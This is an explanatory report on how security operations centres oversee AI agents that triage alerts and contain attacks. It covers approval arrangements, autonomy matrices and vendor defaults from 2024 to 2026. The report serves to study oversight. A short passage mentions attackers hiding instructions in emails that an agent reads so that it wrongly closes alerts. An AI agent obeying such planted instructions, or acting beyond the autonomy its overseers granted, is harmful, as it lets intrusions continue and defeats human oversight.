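# Human Approval of AI Agents in Security Operations, 2024 to 2026

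## How a security operations centre works and what an agent does in it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, investigates alerts and responds to them. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, calls it the operational focal point for this work. A company can staff its own SOC or pay an outside provider to run one. A growing number of SOCs also use SOC agents, which are language-model systems that choose their own investigative steps, call security tools and reach a verdict on an alert. An agent may then propose an action, such as disconnecting a computer from the network or disabling someone's account, and companies commonly want a person to approve it before it takes effect.

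SOCs typically sort their analysts into tiers. In Microsoft's *Understand SecOps roles*, a triage analyst (Tier 1) sees each alert first, handles the familiar kinds and passes the harder ones up. An investigation analyst (Tier 2) leads the response to complex or serious cases. Threat hunters (Tier 3) look for intruders who have not set off an alert. Detection engineers write and repair the rules that produce the alerts, and a manager oversees the operation. In a small organisation, a few people cover all these jobs.

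Analysts do most of their daily work through a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the organisation into one searchable store and raises an alert when records match a rule. Endpoint detection and response software (EDR) runs on laptops and servers, records what programs do there, and can isolate a machine. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) runs scripted playbooks, fixed sequences of steps across several tools. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) places the SIEM in the detection and analysis phases, and EDR and SOAR in the response phase.

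### One alert, from rule to closure

Suppose an accountant's account logs in from Oslo at 9:02 and from São Paulo at 9:09. Security staff call this impossible travel. Microsoft, whose login service can raise alerts for it, defines it as activity from distant places in less time than it would take to travel between them.

A detection rule that only compared two times and two estimated locations would fire constantly, so working versions have exceptions. According to Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, the company's detection spends seven days learning a new user's habits before it raises any alert about a new location. It also ignores a trip if the customer has marked the network addresses at both ends as safe, but still raises an alert if only one end is marked. Microsoft runs the calculation offline after the login, so whoever logged in from São Paulo may already be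 reading the accountant's mail when the alert appears.

The rule that a SOC adds on top can be very short. Morowczynski and Lee's (2023) *Atypical Travel*, a public rule for a closely related Microsoft detection, matches a single log field, which holds Microsoft's label for the type of risk. In their note on false positives, they recommend looking at the flagged session alongside the user's other logins. The alert therefore gives the analyst grounds for suspicion but very little of the evidence needed to confirm or dismiss it.

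The Tier 1 analyst then triages the alerts in the SIEM's queue, taking a quick first look at each to decide whether it deserves an investigation and how soon. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US standards institute NIST, advises against taking incidents in order of arrival. It suggests ranking them by factors such as the importance of the affected system and the stage the attack seems to have reached. An incident involving an accountant who can release payments would rank near the top.

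The Tier 2 analyst then investigates, since the alert could have many innocent explanations. The accountant may be using a VPN, which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, so the login seems to come from that server's location. Microsoft also describes a phone in airplane mode that still counts as connected to the company's mail service during a flight and sets off the alert when it reconnects on landing. To tell these cases from a stolen password, the analyst searches the SIEM for earlier logins from Brazil and compares the device and browser with the ones the accountant normally uses. The analyst can also check the EDR for odd programs on the laptop or ring the accountant's manager.

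The account's activity after the login is often enough for the analyst to tell whether it was compromised. According to Microsoft's guidance, a large download of files from the new location is a strong sign of compromise. An unrecognised rule that forwards the accountant's mail to an unknown address is an even stronger sign, and the analyst can then assume that an intruder controls the mailbox.

The investigation ends in a verdict that the alert is malicious, benign or uncertain. Microsoft divides the harmless cases into two categories. A "benign true positive" is activity that was suspicious but authorised, such as a penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to attack it. A false positive, in Microsoft's terms, is an alert on activity that was simply not malicious. Other organisations combine the two categories, so the same alert can count as a correct detection at one SOC and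 a false alarm at another, which makes their statistics hard to compare.

If the verdict is malicious, the team moves to containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. For impossible travel, Microsoft recommends suspending the user, marking the account as compromised and resetting the password. An analyst can take these steps by hand or start a SOAR playbook that does them all. If the laptop is also infected, the EDR can isolate it. The team then removes anything the intruder left behind, such as the forwarding rule, and restores the accountant's access.

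Closure ends work on the alert. After a real attack, it may require paperwork. For example, the *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, require a completed checklist and a final report before CISA closes its ticket on an incident they cover. An analyst can close a benign alert in moments by dismissing it, and may also add the VPN's addresses to the safe list so that the same alert does not come back. If the analyst was wrong to call the alert benign, the intruder keeps the account, and nothing in the queue prompts anyone to look again.

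### Why most alerts are benign

A true positive is an alert on malicious activity, and a false positive is an alert on harmless activity. A false negative is malicious activity that raises no alert, and a true negative is harmless activity that raises none. Recall is the share of malicious activity that a detection rule catches. Precision is the share of its alerts that point to malicious activity. The base rate is the share of all activity that is malicious, and it affects precision more than most people expect.

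Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small installation with a couple of dozen users. He assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 20 intrusion records per million. The table uses those figures and adds a rule with 70% recall that fires on one in every thousand harmless records.

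| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious records | 14 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless records | 1,000 (false positives) | 998,980 (true negatives) | 999,980 |
| Total | 1,014 | 998,986 | 1,000,000 |

Precision here is 14 out of 1,014, or 1.4%. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of harmless records that set off the rule, then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

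When b is this small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also tiny. Better recall barely raises precision. Even a rule that caught all 20 malicious records would have a precision of only 2%. Cutting f to one in 100,000 would raise precision to 58%, because it would leave about 10 false alerts against 14 real ones. Axelsson doubted that detectors could get f that low and keep a decent recall.

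Axelsson said his inputs were assumptions about a network of the 1990s, but the effect persists with much more favourable ones. UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection* gives an example in which attacks make up 1% of traffic and the detector is right 90% of the time on both attacks and harmless connections. About 92% of the detector's alarms are still false. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in this setting, since a rule that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records in the table correctly.

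Detection engineers cannot eliminate false alerts by tightening the rules, because attackers try to make their activity look ordinary. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) points to attacks that run through commercial cloud services or use legitimate programs. A rule broad enough to catch these attacks will also flag employees doing normal work.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) gives the example of a network monitoring rule that looks for a particular user-agent string, the label a program sends to a web server to identify itself. Some harmless software sends the same label, so every request it makes raises an alert. The engineer could make the rule look for traits closer to the malicious act, but it would then miss some attacks. Other options are to write exceptions for the known software or to limit the rule to one alert per machine in a given period.

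*The Price of Pessimism*, however, cites surveys that put false positives at only 20 to 32%. These figures may be lower partly because respondents left out suspicious activity that turned out to be authorised, or thought only of alerts that remained after earlier filtering. The arithmetic gives good reason to expect that most alerts from any broad rule will be benign, but it does not give the proportion for a particular SOC.

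### What the agent does

A SOC agent takes over much of the work between an alert entering the queue and the verdict on it, working in a loop. The language model receives the alert text and a list of tools, then writes brief reasoning and requests a tool call, such as a log search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then either requests another call or stops and writes its report.

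In the accountant's case, the first call might fetch a month of logins and show none from Brazil. A second might show that the São Paulo address does not belong to the company's VPN, and a third might reveal a mail-forwarding rule created at 9:14. The report would set out these findings, give a verdict of malicious, and recommend suspending the account and resetting the password.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, describe an experimental system in enough detail to follow each step:

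1. A fixed query summarises the available network logs: how many events and alerts there were, and which addresses and rules account for most of them.
2. A language model reads the alert and this overview and draws up a plan. It picks up to four ready-made queries, may write one of its own, and must include a keyword search of the plain-text logs.
3. Conventional code checks the plan and runs it. The model's own query can only read data, within a set time window, and each query returns five rows at most.
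4. A second call to the model condenses the results into a summary with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
5. A third call reads the summary and returns malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for more evidence. In that last case the loop runs once more.

In one of their examples, the logs contain 286 failed logins to a single account. The model outputs a verdict of "malicious" with a confidence of 0.9, a paragraph of reasons, and a list of next steps that begins with an immediate password reset. The model generated the 0.9 as text, guided by its instructions, and it is not a measured accuracy rate. The call that produces the verdict receives only a summary of the logs, so any error in the summary passes into the verdict.

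Eilertsen and colleagues say their pipeline is more constrained than a proper agent because its stages always run in the same order. A fuller agent would decide which tools to call, in what order, and when it had enough evidence.

Unlike a scripted playbook, an agent chooses its own steps. A playbook for impossible travel might message the accountant and the accountant's manager, wait for a reply, and suspend the account if neither recognises the login. The playbook's author wrote every branch in advance, so anyone can read the script to find out what it will do. Some playbooks pause until an analyst clicks to continue, a forerunner of the approval step for agents. An agent decides what to do from the evidence as it goes, so it can handle cases no one scripted, but two runs on the same alert can differ.

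A chat assistant can explain a log entry or draft a search, but the analyst runs the investigation. The analyst asks each question, reads the answer, works out what to ask next and decides the verdict.

An agent's verdicts can be wrong in the same ways as a rule's alerts, and the base rate again affects how many of the events it flags are real threats. Suppose an agent works through the 1,014 alerts in the table, treats each as a separate case, and judges 98% of the benign ones correctly. It would still call 20 harmless events malicious, and would correctly flag at most 14 real ones. More than half of the containment proposals that reached a human approver would be mistaken.

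### When containment does harm

Each of those mistaken proposals does harm if someone carries it out. If the São Paulo login was only a VPN, suspending the account locks out an accountant who may have salaries to pay that day. Isolating a server stops whatever runs on it, for customers as well as staff. CISA tells responders to weigh the effect on operations, services and evidence before they act, and warns that acting hastily can alert an intruder whose other footholds they have not yet found. Waiting is also risky, since an intruder who keeps access can do more damage. Nelson and colleagues accept some automatic containment, such as quarantining malware, and note that an organisation's leaders may have the final say on drastic steps like shutting down a critical service. A company that deploys an agent has to decide which actions can follow from the agent's verdict alone, and ask whether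 the person who approves the rest can tell a sound verdict from a mistaken one.

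## What counts as human approval

Vendors and security teams describe at least six arrangements as human oversight of an agent. In some, a person decides whether to suspend a particular account, and in others a person only hears about the suspension afterwards or never looks at the case. To compare them, suppose that at 9:20 the agent finishes investigating the accountant's logins from Oslo and São Paulo, classifies them as malicious and recommends suspending the account.

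### Six arrangements

When each action needs approval, the agent's proposal waits until an analyst accepts or rejects it. If the analyst accepts at 9:31, the analyst has decided to suspend the account, but the agent decided which logs to search and what to recommend. The approval latency is the eleven minutes between the proposal and the acceptance, during which an intruder can keep reading the accountant's mail.

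A veto window is a fixed delay after which the action runs unless someone stops it. For example, an agent might announce at 9:20 that it will suspend an account at 9:25. The log may not show whether an analyst read the announcement and decided to let the suspension go ahead, or missed it because they were on the phone, in which case only the agent made the decision.

A person pre-authorises an action by approving it in advance for a whole class of cases. For example, a SOC manager might decide in March that the agent may suspend any account that logs in from a new country and then starts forwarding mail outside the company. When the agent later suspends the accountant's account at 9:20 without asking, it has judged for itself that the case fits the manager's description. The manager's control therefore depends on how the permission is worded. Ordinary software can check whether a forwarding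 rule exists, but if the permission applies whenever the agent is "highly confident", the agent's own judgment determines when it may act. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a scheme by Rob Fuller that pre-authorises only minor actions that are easy to reverse, and records who approved each one and how to undo it.

Under review after the fact, the agent suspends the account on its own at 9:20, and an analyst looks at the case at 11:00 and decides whether to keep the suspension. Even if the analyst restores the account, the accountant has been locked out for 100 minutes, which matters if they had a payment deadline at 10:00.

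In a sample review, an analyst reads one in ten of the agent's cases every Friday to judge how well the agent works in general. The agent decided the accountant's case, and there is a 90% chance that no person will ever examine it.

Notification means that the agent decides on its own to suspend the account, and the manager gets a message at 9:21, after the suspension. If the manager must read the message and can reverse the suspension, notification becomes review after the fact.

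| Arrangement | When a person can step in | If nobody responds | Usual loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before it takes effect | Nothing happens | In the loop |
| Veto window | During the delay | The action runs | On the loop |
| Pre-authorised action | When setting the rule | The action runs | On the loop if someone watches, otherwise out |
| Review after the fact | After it takes effect | The action stands | On or out of the loop |
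| Review of a sample | Afterwards, in some cases | The action stands | Out of the loop |
| Notification | Afterwards, if at all | The action stands | Out of the loop |

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop terms are familiar from the debate over armed robots. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an in-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. *Losing Humanity* also counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, because their supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. Supervision of a security agent would be just as limited if the only analyst on shift at 3 a.m. had two minutes to veto an action.

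Writers on security operations use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) set out five levels of autonomy in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*. At Level 2, the software waits for an analyst's confirmation before it isolates a critical server. They class this as on-the-loop, although it is in-the-loop control by the 2012 definition. They title Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop", although agents at that level isolate infected machines on their own and analysts supervise through periodic review. A buyer who asked for a human in the loop and received Level 3 would have nobody approving isolations.

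Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, draw the lines elsewhere, using a model from the theory of computation in which a program can pause and put a question to an outside source. Here the outside source is a person. They call a question "real" if different answers can lead to different outputs, and they do not count stopping the program as an output. This gives three kinds of set-up:

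- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real questions. The analyst can let the suspension proceed or halt it.
- In an endpoint action, it asks exactly one, at the end. The analyst chooses between suspending the account, resetting the password and ending the suspicious session.
- In an involved interaction, it asks more than one, with no fixed limit. Midway through the investigation, the agent might ask whether the accountant is travelling, and search different logs depending on the answer.

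By this test, a yes-or-no approval prompt is trivial monitoring, which Chiodo and colleagues equate with being on the loop. That label may understate the prompt's value, since they accept that the power to halt is a crucial safety role, and "no" is the right answer if the São Paulo login was only a VPN. But a person with only that power cannot correct a poor proposal, and sees the case only after the agent has finished with it.

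General usage has become looser too. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on military AI, reports that "human in the loop" now conveys "a degree of direct human involvement", a much weaker requirement than a human command. According to *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), a talk on security products, sellers also use "autonomous" for tools that need a person for every action. A buyer will learn more from asking what happens when nobody responds than from either label.

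### Evidence, verdict and action

An analyst who clicks "approve" may be accepting three things. The first is the evidence, such as the agent's finding that the São Paulo address is outside the company's VPN. The second is the verdict that an intruder has the account. The third is the recommended action.

*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) keeps the three apart in a small demonstration. A finance employee's account requests access to a database server it has never used before. The system assembles the evidence, including the employee's privileges and the server's importance, which it rates at 9 out of 10. A language model then proposes three explanations and gives each a confidence score, with 0.74 for stolen credentials used to move through the network, 0.52 for abuse of a login ticket, and 0.21 for a harmless misconfiguration. The scores add up to 1.47, so an approver should not read them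 as the probabilities of competing explanations. The system then tests each explanation against a map of the network and drops the harmless one because it finds no service or task linked to that user.

Finally, it ranks the possible actions by a formula:

score = 0.7 × containment value − 0.3 × business impact

Isolating the employee's workstation has a containment value of 0.92 and an impact of 0.15, for a score of 0.599. Disabling the account has a containment value of 0.84 and an impact of 0.30, for a score of 0.498. An approver could accept all the evidence and the verdict but still object to the ranking. If the workstation was about to send out the month's salaries, the approver might put the impact of isolating it at 0.6. The score for isolation would fall to 0.464, and disabling the account would rank first.

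In the accountant's case, too, the evidence, the verdict and the action can each be wrong separately. The evidence could be wrong because the company's list of VPN addresses is out of date. The verdict could be wrong even if the evidence is right, if the accountant was on a VPN the company does not run and had set up the forwarding rule for an assistant. Or the verdict could be right but the action more disruptive than necessary, if ending the São Paulo session and resetting the password would have been enough to remove the intruder.

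A single button doesn't record which of these the analyst considered. A rejection is just as ambiguous, because it might mean that the login was harmless, or that it was hostile but the account must stay open until the payments have gone out. If the software closes the alert in both cases, the intruder in the second case keeps their access.

### Why closures escape approval

Approval steps usually apply to containment. Strike48's *Human-in-the-Loop Done Right* (2026), a vendor's account of its own product, requires a person's approval for any containment, including isolating a computer or suspending an account, but not for triage. In the company's example, an agent takes in 200 alerts, groups them into three cases, finds that two are false positives and one is a phishing campaign, and writes its report "without a human touching anything". Microsoft also closes emails rated benign without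 anyone reading them.

So a person checks the agent's "malicious" verdicts but often not its "benign" ones, even though a wrong closure lets an attack continue. In the earlier example of 1,014 alerts, 14 were real and the agent judged 98% of the benign ones correctly. If it also missed one of the 14, an approver would see 33 containment proposals, 20 of them mistaken. The other 981 alerts, including the missed intrusion, would close without reaching the approver, so even a flawless approver could not catch it.

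This division is reasonable because asking a person to approve 981 closures would bring back most of the work the agent was meant to remove. Closing an alert also looks harmless because anyone can reopen it with a click, whereas suspending the accountant causes immediate disruption. Many SOCs never examine most of their alerts (Mohsin and colleagues cite a survey in which teams ignored 67%), so the agent may be closing alerts that no one would have reviewed.

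An alert is easy to reopen, but a wrong closure can still fail Zeltser's test for reversibility, which is whether someone can undo an action faster than the damage spreads. An accountant whose account is wrongly suspended calls the help desk within minutes, whereas nobody calls about a wrongly closed alert, so the damage spreads until something else reveals it. The closure also records the alert as benign, which may persuade the next analyst to dismiss a related one. Zeltser warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads, and a mistaken closure would usually help them more than a mistaken suspension.

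The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found a similar pattern in hiring. In a case study in its *Meaningful human involvement*, software grades job applicants red, amber or green, and the manager looks carefully at the greens but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. Most of the employers it dealt with had thought they were using the software only to support human decisions. The law covers decisions about people, not security alerts, but the same reasoning applies to alerts, because one workflow can contain both real human decisions and automated ones.

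Sampling is the usual compromise. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the regulator that oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, suggests auditing a set share of logged decisions, for example 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. A random 10% of the 981 closures would have a 10% chance of including the missed intrusion. If the agent made one such mistake a day, ten days of sampling would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring weakness in an agent, but it is unlikely to catch any particular missed intrusion.

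### When an approval is a real check

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight requires a person to have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. For an analyst reviewing a proposed suspension, the first two mean having access to the evidence, competence, time, authority to refuse, and a chance of changing the outcome. An approval can fail if any one of these five is missing. Sterz and colleagues do not make competence a separate condition, since it works through the others, but a SOC has reason to list it separately because better screens will not fix a lack of training.

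Even an experienced analyst with a free hour and full authority needs access to evidence. If the prompt shows only "Suspend account? Y/N" and the analyst can't see the mail logs, either answer is a guess. Strike48 criticises prompts like this and says its own show the whole investigation, the likely business impact and the alternatives the agent considered. That is a large improvement, but the agent supplies the material, and the company promises an informed decision "in seconds", which leaves no time to compare the material with the raw logs.

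A help-desk worker covering the night shift might see in the logs a new rule forwarding mail to an outside address, but not know that intruders create such rules. The worker might then take it for a holiday arrangement and reject an account suspension that should have gone ahead. The worker is also likely to make the opposite error and approve a suspension that should have been rejected. People who feel unqualified to challenge a system tend to defer to it, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

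Even a skilled analyst with access to every log may not have enough time to review each proposal. An analyst who receives 60 proposals in 15 minutes has 15 seconds for each, less than it takes to search a month of logins. Chiodo and colleagues give an extreme case from outside security, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car first warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had also been looking away from the road, but even an attentive driver could not have reacted in that time.

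A person lacks authority when a refusal would work but they do not feel free to give it. Suppose an analyst at an outside provider sees that the São Paulo address belongs to a VPN server the company added last week. The provider disciplines analysts for mistaken rejections but never for approvals, so the analyst approves. The EDPS describes this fear of overriding a system that may later prove right, and its checklist calls for people to have the authority to halt a system without risk of reprisal.

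In the last case the analyst has everything else and firmly rejects the suspension, but the login service's own rule suspended the account at 9:10. Sterz and colleagues call choices like this "pseudo-options", because the person only seems to influence the result. The EDPS gives the real example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. People may also do the job differently when their choice has no effect. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation and less connected to the outcome than those who had one.

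An analyst can meet all five conditions and still not use them. One who earns a bonus for clearing the queue has an intention that does not suit the role, and one at the end of a double shift may lack the self-control to keep reading. The conditions also vary from one alert to the next, since an analyst with ample time on a quiet day may have almost none during an attack. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a law firm's summary of draft UK guidance, notes that an organisation must assess human involvement every time rather than once for the whole system.

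### Recording who may do what

An agent may need approval for one step and not the next, so a company needs a record of what it allows each agent to do. The Security Autonomy Matrix, which the security practitioner Lenny Zeltser published in August 2026, is a table for keeping that record. Each row covers one workflow. The columns list how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person can approve, override or reverse its actions, what harm remains possible, and when the company must reconsider.

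Zeltser uses five levels of autonomy. At L0 a person does everything, and at L1 the agent only advises. At L2 the agent acts after a person approves, at L3 it acts alone within set limits, and at L4 it acts alone and a person audits it afterwards. L2 therefore corresponds to approval of each action, and L3 is close to pre-authorisation. A veto window would fit at L3, because the action can run without anyone's approval. In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser calls the move from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority.

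The company sets a level for each of five types of action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. D3 Security's *What Are Autonomy Modes?*, a vendor's glossary entry, instead sets the main level by type of alert, then adds approval steps for individual actions within that level. Zeltser's types depend on what the agent can undo by itself. Isolating a computer is a Write, because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a process is a Delete, because the contents of its memory cannot be recovered. Quarantining a file is also a Delete, because recovering it requires a saved copy, and Zeltser does not count such safeguards when assigning a type. By the same test, suspending the accountant is a Write, while resetting the password looks like a Delete, because the agent cannot restore the old one. If an action covers several types, the lowest of their levels applies.

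Closing an alert is also a Write, because the agent can reopen it. A company that entered one level for Write would therefore give the agent as much freedom to suspend accounts as to dismiss alerts, so two rows are safer. In Zeltser's sample table, an analyst must approve before any computer is isolated. In a separate row, an agent that sorts reports of software flaws may close exact duplicates on its own, and a person checks a sample of them each week. The rows below apply the format to impossible travel, with invented values.

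| | Containing the account | Closing the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read L4; Write L2 (suspends the account); Delete L2 (resets the password); Send L2 (messages the employee's manager) | Read L4; Write L3 (closes only if the address is on the VPN list and no new forwarding rule exists) |
| Accountable person | SOC manager | SOC manager |
| Gate | An analyst approves each action | An analyst reads a random 10% each week and reopens any mistakes |
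| Remaining harm and safeguard | An employee is locked out; the help desk can restore access | An intruder keeps the account; closure never adds an address to the VPN list |
| Reconsider when | Two wrong suspensions in a quarter keep Write at L2; expires in six months | One wrong closure returns Write to L2; expires in three months |

Every row has an expiry date. If the accountable person has not renewed it by then, everything above L2 drops to L2, so a person must approve each action the agent used to take alone, including each log search. Renewal is supposed to be based on the agent's recent record in that workflow. A significant change to the underlying model also reopens the decision, since the agent was given its permissions under the old model. Expiry dates are useful because permissions otherwise tend to outlast the reasons for them, and a warning sign leads to a review only if someone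 notices it.

Some rows of the matrix will describe controls that the software cannot enforce because, as Zeltser acknowledges, few products can hold one type of action for approval while letting another run. The columns name the approver but don't record what that person sees or how long they have to decide. This omission matters especially when a row expires. On the morning after the closure row lapses, analysts could face hundreds of closures and log searches to approve. Zeltser intends that friction to make the accountable person renew the row promptly, and suggests counting renewals made without evidence because the quickest way to clear the queue is to sign the row again without reading it.

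## Where vendors put the approval step, 2024 to 2026

A company can require approval before containment only if its security product has a setting for it, and the vendor's default applies until someone changes it. Between 2024 and 2026, the large vendors' language-model products went from answering analysts' questions to closing alerts, and then to containing attacks. Most of these products still let a customer require approval for each action. But an administrator can often turn that requirement off for a whole class of actions, and vendors rarely required approval to close benign alerts. Older kinds of automation were already suspending accounts without approval before the language-model products began containing attacks.

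### Approval before agents

Security teams used scripted playbooks to contain attacks long before they used agents. The *Containment Plan* playbook from Palo Alto Networks, a large US security vendor, has separate scripts for isolating a computer, disabling an account, quarantining a file and ending a user's session.

Whoever writes a playbook decides where it stops for a person. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* describes how a playbook in Google's security platform can ask the analyst whether some activity is normal for a person in that role, then escalate the case or mark it as a false positive depending on the answer. The playbook can also stop before a sensitive action, such as isolating a computer, and wait for approval. The analyst's answer to the question decides the verdict, but approving the isolation may only mean accepting a verdict the software has already reached.

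Darktrace, a British security company, let customers choose whether its software needed approval before acting. The software learns how each device normally behaves and, during a suspected attack, restricts the device to that behavior. Darktrace's data sheet *Antigena Network* describes a Human Confirmation Mode, in which staff confirm the recommended actions, and an Active Mode, in which the software acts alone. Customers can use either mode through a phone app.

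Darktrace treats human confirmation as a temporary stage for customers. Its *Stop the clock* calls this "a starter mode" and describes an intrusion at a customer still using it, where nobody gave the necessary approval. AAA Washington, a motoring club, also started in this mode because it was risk-averse, according to Darktrace's *Keep the car running*. IT Brief New Zealand reports that many organisations start this way.

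Microsoft went further and left out the approval step in automatic attack disruption, a feature it added to its Defender security suite in 2023. The feature disables accounts and cuts off devices while an attack is under way. It relies on what Microsoft calls purpose-built models and detectors, so it is not a SOC agent that plans its own investigation. *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024) notes that the feature was on by default and covered ransomware, fraud through hijacked mailboxes, and accounts whose passwords an attacker had guessed.

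Microsoft Defender has an automation level for each group of devices, which determines whether it fixes threats by itself or waits for approval. Microsoft recommends full automation. Attack disruption runs without manual approval even at the "semi" level, so an administrator who wants to approve containment could easily choose that level by mistake. To exclude a group from automatic containment, the administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises only for a small number of devices.

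A customer posting as mtcsb on Microsoft's forum asked how to turn off every automated action in Defender for Identity, the part of the suite that protects accounts. The customer had found only a list for excluding users one at a time. Another user replied that every disruption they had seen was justified, and pointed to the undo button. This is only one exchange, but it is consistent with the rest of the design, which makes undoing an action easier than opting out of it.

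Analysts can undo all of attack disruption's automatic actions. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the incident page shows a notice of the disruption and labels the suspended users and contained devices, each of which an analyst can release. Other software can also reverse these actions by accident. Microsoft warns that a script meant to keep every active employee's account enabled could re-enable one that attack disruption has just disabled.

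### 2024: assistants that advised

The language-model products of 2024 did much less. Purple AI, from the US vendor SentinelOne, helped analysts hunt for intruders, suggested queries and wrote reports, according to Digitalisation World's *SentinelOne 'revolutionises' cybersecurity with Purple AI*. Analysts had to carry out any suggestion themselves, so the product needed no separate approval step. In Zeltser's scheme this is L1, where the agent only advises.

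Vendors soon presented these assistants as something to improve on. At the 2025 RSA security conference, CrowdStrike, a US vendor known for its endpoint software, contrasted new features of its Charlotte AI with "ask-and-respond" copilots (CrowdStrike, 2025). Palo Alto Networks turned its Cortex Copilot into an Agentic Assistant that can plan and take action, according to the company's *Release Highlights*.

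In some products, agents still only give advice by default. According to CrowdStrike's 2026 product page, *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, the company's ready-made agents provide only information, summaries and recommendations. They can change a customer's systems only after an authorised member of the security team has configured and approved such actions.

### 2025: agents that closed alerts

Vendors took their first large step away from human approval by letting agents close alerts. CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI Detection Triage, announced before the 2025 RSA conference, filters out false positives and closes low-risk alerts, according to Intelligent CISO's *CrowdStrike announces availability of agentic AI, Charlotte AI Detection Triage*. The customer sets the criteria. According to CrowdStrike's product page, each verdict comes with a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation,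 and the customer's playbooks can determine whether to escalate, close or reroute the alert.

At the conference, CrowdStrike added a feature called Agentic Response. CrowdStrike's *Stopping Cloud Breaches at Machine Speed* describes something closer to investigation than to the containment the name suggests. The software generates and answers the questions an experienced analyst would ask. Buyers therefore can't tell from the word "response" whether a product can suspend a user.

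Google Cloud announced an alert triage agent the same spring, with a preview for selected customers. It investigated alerts, gave verdicts and kept a log of its evidence and reasoning. By the public preview, it also recommended next steps, according to Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead*.

Microsoft made its Phishing Triage Agent generally available at its 2025 Ignite conference (Microsoft, 2025). The agent handles emails that employees report as suspicious. According to Microsoft, over 90% of these reports are false positives in most organisations, and the agent resolves them without an analyst. When an email is malicious, a separate Defender feature looks for similar threats and proposes remedies, which analysts review and approve.

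Microsoft has since renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent and begun extending it to cloud and identity alerts. One of the identity alerts, still in preview, flags inbox rules that may belong to an email fraud, such as the rule forwarding the accountant's mail. Microsoft describes what would happen to that alert:

1. The agent assigns the alert to itself and adds an "Agent" tag to the incident.
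2. It examines the evidence and decides whether the alert is a true or false positive.
3. If it decides on a false positive, it resolves the alert.
4. If it decides on a true positive, it leaves the incident open for an analyst to investigate and act on.

The agent's permissions support this division. For identity alerts, it needs permission to read security data and manage alerts, and Microsoft recommends granting nothing more. With those permissions, it could close the accountant's alert but not suspend the account. Attack disruption, in the same suite, could still suspend the account without human approval, so a buyer who looked only at the agent would wrongly conclude that Defender leaves containment to people.

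An analyst can check a closure on the incident page, where a card gives the verdict and the main evidence, and a further click opens a diagram of the agent's steps. The analyst can also change the classification there. But Microsoft does not describe any required review of benign closures, or any sample of them that the software sends to a person. The performance measures it lists are the agent's daily activity, average triage time and use of computing capacity. A SOC manager would need to arrange a separate check to find out how often the closures are wrong.

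When the agent gets an email verdict wrong, an analyst can explain why, preview the resulting lesson and save it for future cases. Microsoft doesn't yet offer this for identity or cloud alerts, so correcting the verdict on the accountant's forwarding rule would not change how the agent handles the next such rule.

Some of these closures replace earlier automation rather than human review. Defender has a built-in rule that automatically resolves alerts about emails employees report, and customers must turn it off because the agent skips resolved alerts. For companies that used the rule, the agent may add scrutiny.

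### 2026: agents that contain threats

Palo Alto Networks announced two features for its Cortex products in May 2026. One of them, Agentic Response, starts an agent when an alert matches a rule the customer wrote. The agent then runs by itself and needs a person only to approve sensitive actions, according to the company's *Agentic Response preview*. The feature is in preview, and customers have to request it, according to the company's *Create an automation rule*.

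The distinction between sensitive and ordinary actions comes from Palo Alto Networks' *Manage actions*. The company marks its ready-made actions as sensitive if they change real systems, such as by isolating a computer or revoking a user's access. Customers decide which of their custom actions are sensitive. An administrator can also relabel any ready-made action as non-sensitive. The agent then no longer needs approval for it, so this one change would pre-authorise the action in every later case.

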